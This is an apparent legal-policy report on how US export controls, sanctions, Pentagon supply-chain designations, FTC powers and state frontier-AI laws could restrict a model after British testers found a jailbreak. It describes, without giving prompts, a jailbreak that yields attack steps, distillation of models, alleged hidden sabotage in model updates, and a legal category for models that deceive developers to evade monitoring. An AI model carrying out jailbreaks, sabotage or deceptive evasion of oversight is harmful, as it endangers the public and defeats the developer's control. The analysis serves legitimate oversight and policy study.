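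The two provisions also differ on whether it matters that other models can do the same thing. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability. Section 4817 favors the first approach because the departments must consider foreign development, so they would have had to address Anthropic's claim that a Chinese model could produce the same demonstration as Fable. Section 744.22 has no such requirement, so BIS can more easily argue that a risk is unacceptable even if other models pose it too. The best reason for allowing this is Hoefer's point that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

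### Controlling the weights

Both provisions apply only if there is an item to control and an export of it. Rozenshtein considers whether the government might be controlling the model's weights, its answers, or any use of the running model.

A model's weights fit export control law most easily, because sending them to a foreign company is much like sending it the plans for a machine. If Anthropic copied Fable's weights to a server in London, it would be exporting them. If it gave them to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that would probably be a deemed export to Canada.

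Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on the weights alone would not stop a customer in Moscow from asking Fable a question. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees and any foreign partners or data centers that hold a copy. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government and, in the longer run, make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

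In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and added the weights of some advanced models to the control list as entry 4E091. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the entry covered certain "closed-weight" models, which excludes models whose developers had published the weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule*.

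The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS removed 4E091 in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, so the control list now has no entry specifically for model weights. An official could still restrict a particular model's weights under section 744.22, which doesn't depend on the list, but would have to show a military-intelligence risk, which the Biden rule didn't require.

### Controlling the answers

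The government could instead treat a model's dangerous answer as the export. ECRA defines technology broadly, as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, whether or not the information is in physical form. Suppose the EAR control the technology for producing a certain pathogen, and a user in another country asks a model how to produce it and gets instructions. Rozenshtein thinks ECRA's definition arguably covers the answer, and the answer has plainly reached someone abroad.

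The theory fits the British report quite well. The EAR generally don't apply to information that anyone can find in a library, but the British testers got working steps that went well beyond such information. If the steps concerned a controlled weapon, giving them to a foreign customer might be an export of controlled technology.

However, a control on answers would be much narrower than the June order. The Canadian programmer could keep using Fable to fix his company's software, because few of the answers he needs would be controlled. The order makes sense on this theory only as a precaution, if officials can't trust Anthropic's filters to block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein points out that the two sides disagreed about whether the filters were good enough. If Anthropic accurately described CAISI's praise for the safeguards, the precaution is harder to defend.

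The letter also wasn't written as a control on answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the two models but no controlled items that their answers might help someone make. Mayer Brown similarly objects that information is technology only if it is necessary for some item (or "required" for it, the stricter word used in parts of the regulations), and the letter did not identify one. An official could avoid this problem in a new letter by naming the weapon or attack tool she was worried about.

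### Controlling access to the running model

The June order worked because it treated every use by a foreign person as needing a license, but this was also its most legally doubtful feature.

For users inside the United States, export control law covers access to a model only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user does not see the item even briefly. Harvard Law Review points out that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer back without seeing the model's weights, source code or architecture.

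For users abroad, the government could rely on the ordinary meaning of export, which includes sending an item out of the country. But BIS has long held that letting people use software over the internet doesn't send it anywhere. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it issued related opinions in 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown says that companies widely rely on all three opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

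Another law firm, Wiley, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a company could host commercial software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a license key or controlled technology. Ordinary use of Fable seems to meet these conditions, except perhaps when the model's answer is itself controlled.

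The government's best argument is probably that rivals can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October proposal in Congress to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies resist such campaigns. A government lawyer might argue that if enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling those answers to a rival is close to giving it the model.

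Harvard Law Review's reply draws on the EAR's older distinction between source code, which programmers write and people can read, and object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. Releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Likewise, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because the model can be distilled.

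The comparison helps but doesn't settle the matter for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But the developer of a hosted model doesn't send the code, which is a problem for the government's case. Distillation also takes many questions, so it might justify limiting suspicious accounts that send them in bulk, but it can't easily justify cutting off a programmer who asks a few dozen a day. The new classifier introduced before the June order ended dealt with a jailbreak, which suggests that copying wasn't the administration's main concern.

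Some lawyers find the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials can sensibly stop a deemed export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that letting someone use Fable is a deemed export, which the government would have to prove.

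BIS might have found a more suitable power in the same 2021 rule that created section 744.22. According to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, some license requirements apply to what Americans do for military-intelligence users even if the items involved are not subject to the EAR. The government could then say that Anthropic was providing a service to a hostile military, without calling the service an export. But this power covers help to military intelligence organizations, and it would be difficult to stretch it to cover hundreds of millions of ordinary users. Published accounts of the June letter don't mention it.

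Under current law, the government can probably control weights and some dangerous answers, but it probably can't require a license for every foreign use of a hosted model. BIS could try to reinterpret "export" and "release". It would be in a better position if it did so openly and gave reasons, instead of contradicting its published advice in a private letter.

### The Remote Access Security Act

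On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS the power that Lutnick claimed to have already.

The bill would add "remote access" to the activities the department can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the commerce secretary determines that this could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also amend the provision on individual notices so the department could send an "is informed" letter about remote access. The text and debate are in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

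Mike Lawler, the Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". He was mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centers they don't own. But Representative Michael Baumgartner's examples of risky activity included foreigners gaining access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is close to what the administration feared about Fable.

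The bill is useful evidence of a gap in the law, because members of both parties thought BIS needed new authority, but it isn't proof. Courts are cautious about interpreting an old statute based on what a later Congress tried to pass, and one of the bill's supporters, Gabe Amo, said only that current law doesn't "explicitly" cover remote access. A government lawyer could argue that the House was clarifying a power BIS already had, but that argument is weaker because BIS took more or less the opposite position in three published opinions.

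If the bill became law, it would remove most of the doubt about hosted models, at least for a model that counts as an item subject to ECRA. It might also give BIS more power than its supporters realized. Baumgartner described it as covering people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition applies to any "foreign person," lists no countries, and doesn't require the person to be abroad. It would seem to cover a Canadian in Texas using a model on a server in Virginia.

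The bill adds only one check, and it is weak. The commerce secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but wouldn't need their approval. A private letter to one company isn't obviously a regulation, so the department might be able to repeat what it did in June without telling the committees.

The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the legislation in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), saying it would close a "dangerous loophole". The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists Senate passage as pending.

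### A November rule about chips

Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, according to S&P Global. BIS is not known to have published any since. The remote access rule it issued in November covers the chips that run AI, not the models.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

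The rule's design suggests that current law has limits. BIS required a license for shipping the chip, which is plainly an export, and made the requirement depend on how customers would later use the chip. It didn't declare that renting a chip over the internet is an export. This approach doesn't help with a model on an American server, because nobody ships anything.

BIS's position on remote access may be changing. Wiley thinks BIS's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but doesn't completely overturn it. Morrison Foerster warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center arrangements were legal. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and developers of hosted models would benefit from asking whether BIS still stands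 by the advice it gave about software in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

### The lawsuit nobody decided

The courts had one chance to rule on whether the June order was lawful. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depended on Anthropic's models. Its software team included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to set the order aside.

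Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its statutory authority by treating access to a hosted model as a release. Legion was a good plaintiff for this argument because it was an American company with an ordinary commercial use for the model and foreign staff whom the order directly targeted. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", since competitors wouldn't wait for it to catch up.

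The government restored access a week later, and Legion dropped the suit before any ruling, so the government avoided defending its theory and can use it again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat until there were clear rules, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A developer that receives the next letter will have law review essays and law firms' advice on its side, but no court decision.

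### A letter about the model in the British report

A letter appeals to the official with three weeks left mainly because it is fast. If she persuaded the department to act on the British report as quickly as it acted on Amazon's, the department could restrict the model well before the launch.

But she would need a better legal basis than Lutnick had. Section 744.22 of the EAR concerns hostile military intelligence services, whereas according to the British report, a capable criminal could carry out the attack. If the attack is biological, section 744.4 would suit her better, because it lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will contribute to chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. If the attack is on computer networks and the worry is ordinary crime, no provision fits as well.

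Suppose the letter requires a license for any foreign use of the unreleased model. Without one, the company can't launch abroad and must cut off any foreign partners with early access. It can still launch in the United States on schedule if it can tell American users from foreign ones. If it can't, the order will keep Americans from using the model too.

The same is true once the model is hosted and on sale. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. HSF Kramer noticed that, while the order was in force, the company updated its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer with a working identity check could obey the same order by blocking only foreigners. An American criminal could then use the jailbreak as easily as before, and export control law would give the department no obvious way to stop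 him.

Better identity checks would make export controls more precise. A company that knows its customers can deny access to a suspected foreign agent without cutting off Canadian programmers, so an order would be easier to defend legally. But a narrower order would also be less likely to stop a model's launch, which would make export controls less useful in an emergency.

A broad letter would also cut off the UK AISI testers who found the problem, because they are foreign. The Next Web reports that they lost access to Anthropic's models in June while still evaluating them. The official will want them to check the company's fix, so her letter should exempt them by name. She can follow the June 26 letter, which let organizations listed in an annex use Mythos 5 without a license.

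Weights that anyone can already download may not be subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 generally exempts published software and technology, meaning software and technology made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review suggests this exemption might have helped Anthropic with Fable, because so many people had access to it. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but couldn't copy it. The exemption fits the downloadable variant much better, because once the weights are on a public website, the company can argue that they are no longer subject to the EAR. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat a letter under section 744.22 or section 744.4.

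The government would still have some arguments. Developers often publish weights under licenses that limit what people can do with them, and a license that restricts redistribution might take the model outside the exemption. BIS can also change the exemption by regulation, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let people print guns at home. Those files stay under export control even when someone posts them online. But a similar rule for model weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge from people who publish them.

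If the company plans to publish the weights on launch day, the official should act before then. Until they are published, the weights are probably subject to the EAR, and BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. A letter could require the company to get a license before the upload. The company might reply that it doesn't need permission because publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations. No court has decided this question for model weights, but the dispute would at least take place while the company still had the only copies.

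## Sanctions, procurement bans and consumer protection law

Export controls restrict what foreigners can use, but an American criminal might exploit the British jailbreak. Officials could try other federal laws. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the options for the Institute for Law & AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They thought a strong licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing law might achieve some of the same goals. The existing authorities they found most promising included the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

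Since July 2024, the Commerce Department has used the export rules to force two models offline, and the Supreme Court has narrowed the emergency powers Act. The Pentagon has used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic, which led to conflicting court rulings on how harshly the government can treat an American AI developer.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He doesn't have to warn anyone first, so an order can take effect the day he signs it.

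An American company made the model in the British report, so the US government would have to say that the threat comes from foreigners who might use it. It might not need to declare a new emergency, because President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and later presidents have renewed it. But his order covers attackers, and in June 2025 President Trump limited its sanctions to foreign persons. The Treasury Department could use it to freeze the assets of a Russian gang that exploited the jailbreak, but not those of the American company that failed to fix it.

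A new order could prohibit the developer from selling foreigners access to its model. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so the government wouldn't have to call the service an export (*Harvard Law Review*). Stopping sales to Americans would be much harder. The government might argue that the developer's foreign investors have an interest in the model. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them (*Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill*). But if a few foreign shareholders were enough, the Act would cover almost every large American company.

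IEEPA also has an exemption that export control law lacks. Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, the president can't use the Act to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and Congress later extended the exemption to materials in any format. Two federal judges relied on it to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. The government said it was restricting a company's services, but the judges found that the ban probably regulated the videos and messages that people shared. Congress eventually passed a separate law about TikTok.

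The exemption for informational materials probably protects downloadable AI model weights better than hosted access. Several of the Treasury's sanctions programs deny the exemption to material that doesn't fully exist when the transaction takes place. Published weights are already a finished file, but a hosted model writes its answer after the customer asks. Legion LegalTech argued in its abandoned lawsuit that Anthropic's models were informational materials, but no judge considered the point.

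On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

A ban on selling model access abroad would be more likely to survive in court than the tariffs were, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. An order requiring every American developer to submit to testing would probably fail. IEEPA doesn't mention such a power, and the justices who objected to unlimited tariffs would object to it for much the same reasons. The ruling seems to strengthen Ball and Frazier's doubts about using IEEPA for mandatory vetting.

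### The 2019 order on communications technology

In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which lets the commerce secretary ban risky communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. Under the department's rules, officials make an initial finding and give the company 30 days to respond. The department normally has 180 days to reach a final decision.

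In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, to consumers as well as businesses. An order like this can therefore take a program off the American market altogether, and it might work well against a dangerous Chinese model.

It doesn't help with an American one, unless the developer answers to a foreign adversary or built its product on an adversary's technology. The Harvard Law Review adds that the order was meant for imports, while the June dispute was about foreigners using an American product. Even for a suitable target, the 30-day response period would end after a launch three weeks away.

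### Two designations of one company

Two other laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 of title 10 dates from 2010 and covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or built into weapons. To use it, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain these findings to Congress.

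The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and civilian agencies can use it too. An agency must normally notify a supplier and consider its response before excluding it, but in an urgent case the agency can exclude the supplier first. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

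The Pentagon used both laws in its dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to accept his terms. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determinations on March 3.

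Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because a different court reviews each law. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The court saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, MeriTalk reported, and didn't want judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a war.

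The surviving designation stopped the military and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but it did not restrict the public market. In the California case, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude commercially and for other agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June while the designation was in force, and the administration had to use a different law when it wanted Fable offline.

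A designation can still hurt a company badly. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about the measures. An official might therefore be tempted to threaten a designation to delay a launch.

### The California judgment

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims against the Pentagon. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how little evidence it had. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

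Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which Michael linked in his memo to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

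Lin held that this was unconstitutional retaliation for protected speech. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without a security complaint, and officials punished the company the day after its chief executive publicly criticized their position. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand, even though no emergency excused this.

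The designation also failed under section 3252. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained to Congress what less intrusive measures he considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, but Pentagon regulations required one from the undersecretary for intelligence.

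The timing further weakened the government's case. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close". Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, and concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

Lin did reject one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company hadn't adequately argued it. She also made clear that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

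An official with the British report would have better evidence than Michael did, because another laboratory can repeat the test. But she would need to have the right office assess the risk before anyone announced a decision, and to show the company as much of the evidence as she could. She should also try to keep her superiors from posting about the case on social media until the paperwork is done.

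### The appeals court ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wider definition in the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. He held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so a bad motive isn't necessary.

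Anthropic repeated that it had no back door into the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without studying every way each contractor might use Claude.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving notice. The majority said any mistake was harmless, because the company got the supporting documents on March 19, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3. Lin had refused to treat the procedural errors in her case as harmless, since fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

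The courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Some of the difference may be because Lin was also reviewing the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked the company's politics and tried to cut it off from every military contractor. But both courts considered formal designations made on the same day for much the same reasons, so they can't easily both be right about the motive. The rulings conflict less on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

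Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 Act covered only deceptive and subversive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading of the Act is more convincing. Suppliers routinely restrict how customers use their software, and an ordinary license term could count as a national security threat under the majority's definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly complains that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

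On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November, and the designation remains in force.

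### Whether a jailbreak is a supply-chain risk

The British finding might fit the 2018 Act better than Anthropic's contract terms did. Someone who jailbreaks a model manipulates how it operates, often with deceptive prompts, so even Henderson's reading could cover a hostile jailbreaker.

To count as a supply-chain risk, a jailbreak has to endanger the government's own systems. The Pentagon would have a good reason to remove a model if an attacker could hide the jailbreak in a document that a military system reads. But it is hard to call the jailbreak a risk in the government's supply chain if it only helps a criminal with his own account attack a hospital.

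In either case the model would still launch on December 28. The official might threaten a designation to get a delay, but if the record showed that she wanted to control public sales, her concern about military systems would look like a pretext.

She would do better to work through ordinary purchasing. An agency could require in its contracts that a model's safeguards have withstood tests by CAISI and UK AISI. The D.C. Circuit was sympathetic to an agency that refused to deal without a term it thought essential, and Lin accepted that the government can choose its suppliers. A developer that wanted federal customers would then have a reason to fix the jailbreak, though one with little government business could ignore the condition.

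### False safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead the public, whether or not they sell to the government. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

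If the developer advertises that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with serious attacks, the British testers' jailbreak would be good evidence that the claim is false. The FTC has brought a case over a similar gap between an AI company's claims and its test results. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when the tool had scored 53 percent in tests on general content. Workado settled. The FTC could also use a British test as evidence, though it would want CAISI or another American expert to repeat the test and be ready to testify.

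A deception case over a frontier model would be harder because developers usually make more careful claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish weaknesses that outside testers find, and a company that says its safeguards can fail hasn't deceived anyone when they do. But the FTC has never accepted that fine print corrects a misleading headline, so it might still have a case if the advertising promised safety and only a long technical document mentioned the failures.

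The developer could also end the deception by changing its advertising. The FTC can ask a federal court for an emergency order against a company that is breaking the law or about to, but a judge would most naturally order the developer to stop making the deceptive claim. The developer could then launch the same model on the same day with a more honest description.

FTC settlements have sometimes gone further. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But the FTC's complaint was about how the company had obtained and kept the photos. The British report is about what a model can do, so the same reasoning wouldn't justify deleting the model.

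To challenge the weak safeguards themselves, the FTC would have to show that releasing a model with them is unfair. This means showing that the release causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the release's benefits. A cyberattack on a hospital could meet the first two parts of the test. The company would answer that a criminal caused the injury, and that millions of people use the model for harmless work.

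### Compulsory questions and the FTC's AI policy

The FTC has more power to get information than to stop a launch. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. If the FTC suspects a violation, it can instead issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena.

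Either would suit the official's questions better than an industrial survey under the Defense Production Act, because the FTC doesn't have to connect the questions to military production. It could ask what the British testers had told the company and whether anyone had rewritten the advertising since. But the commissioners must vote to issue a section 6(b) order. If they approved one on December 7 and allowed 45 days, the answers would be due on January 21, more than three weeks after the launch. A company that refused to answer would face a court case but could keep selling the model in the meantime.

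The FTC might not be able to share confidential material with UK AISI. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share such material with foreign law enforcement agencies, and UK AISI probably isn't one because it has no regulatory powers.

The administration's AI policy makes an unfairness case unlikely. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The original case rested largely on what users might do with the tool, which the FTC concluded wasn't enough to show a violation. A company could make the same argument about a model that might help a criminal.

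This policy leaves more room for a deception case. The Workado case and the questions about companion chatbots both came after Trump took office, so the FTC is still scrutinizing AI companies. It seems most willing to act when a company has made a false claim or when children are at risk. Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, reduced the FTC's independence by putting independent agencies under closer White House supervision. If the White House wanted the model delayed, it could encourage an FTC investigation, but a case that followed visible political pressure would invite the objections that succeeded in California.

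### How the tools compare

The table assumes that the target is an American developer, except where it says otherwise.

| Tool | Speed | Reach over the public | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA order | Same day, once the president signs | Could cut off foreign users; probably not Americans | High, especially for downloadable weights |
| Executive Order 13873 | Up to 180 days | Can end all US sales, but only of technology tied to a foreign adversary | Low against a Chinese or Russian product; very high against an American one |
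| Section 3252 designation | Days | None; covers national security systems | High since the California judgment |
| Designation under the 2018 Act | Days in an urgent case | None; covers government purchasing | Moderate while the rehearing request is pending |
| FTC deception case | Weeks for an emergency court order; often years for a full case | Changes what customers hear, rarely what they can buy | Low if a specific claim is false; high if the aim is to stop a launch |
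| FTC information order | Weeks to months | None | Low |

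## What state laws require when a test finds danger

All the federal tools depend on an official deciding to use them. Three states have passed laws that require frontier model developers to report certain events without being asked. The British jailbreak is almost certainly not one of these events, because the laws mostly define a reportable event by the harm it has caused, and the jailbreak hasn't hurt anyone yet.

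### Three laws with the same definitions

California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, has been in force since January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, replacing the Act's original text. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use "the same core regulatory template". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says they are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

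The laws cover the same companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or started to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

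| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
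| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The 72-hour periods start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the event is reportable, a convincing report from UK AISI could therefore start them before the developer finishes its own investigation.

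All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones. A well-funded startup with little revenue would have to report but would face no stated fine for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

### Whether the British finding is a reportable incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same four categories. Two of these categories depend on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack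 or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

If the British testers got working steps for a biological attack, the finding could well show a catastrophic risk. The laws exclude information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, but these steps went well beyond what a library would supply. If the steps were for a cyberattack, the finding might not even count as a risk. The definition covers only cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, and a criminal who follows the model's instructions is supervising the attack himself. UK AISI's test of Mythos on a 32-step network attack is closer to the definition.

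A finding that shows a catastrophic risk must also fit one of the listed categories to count as an incident. The first category is accessing or modifying a model's weights without authorization, or stealing them, when this results in death or bodily injury. The British testers typed prompts and never accessed or changed the weights. If someone later removed the safeguards from a downloadable copy, the developer could argue that it had authorized the change by publishing the weights. The change would also have to result in death or bodily injury.

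The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It would cover a biological attack that used the jailbreak, but only after the attack. It is also unclear how much harm has to occur. A developer could argue that an attack that killed five people doesn't count, because a catastrophic risk has to be a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50.

The third category, loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The laws don't define loss of control, but the term describes a jailbreak poorly, even when someone gets hurt, because a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user wants.

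Only the fourth category requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. In a jailbreak, it is usually a person who deceives the model. The category also excludes behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so if testers set out to see whether a model will trick its developer and it does, the company doesn't have to report it.

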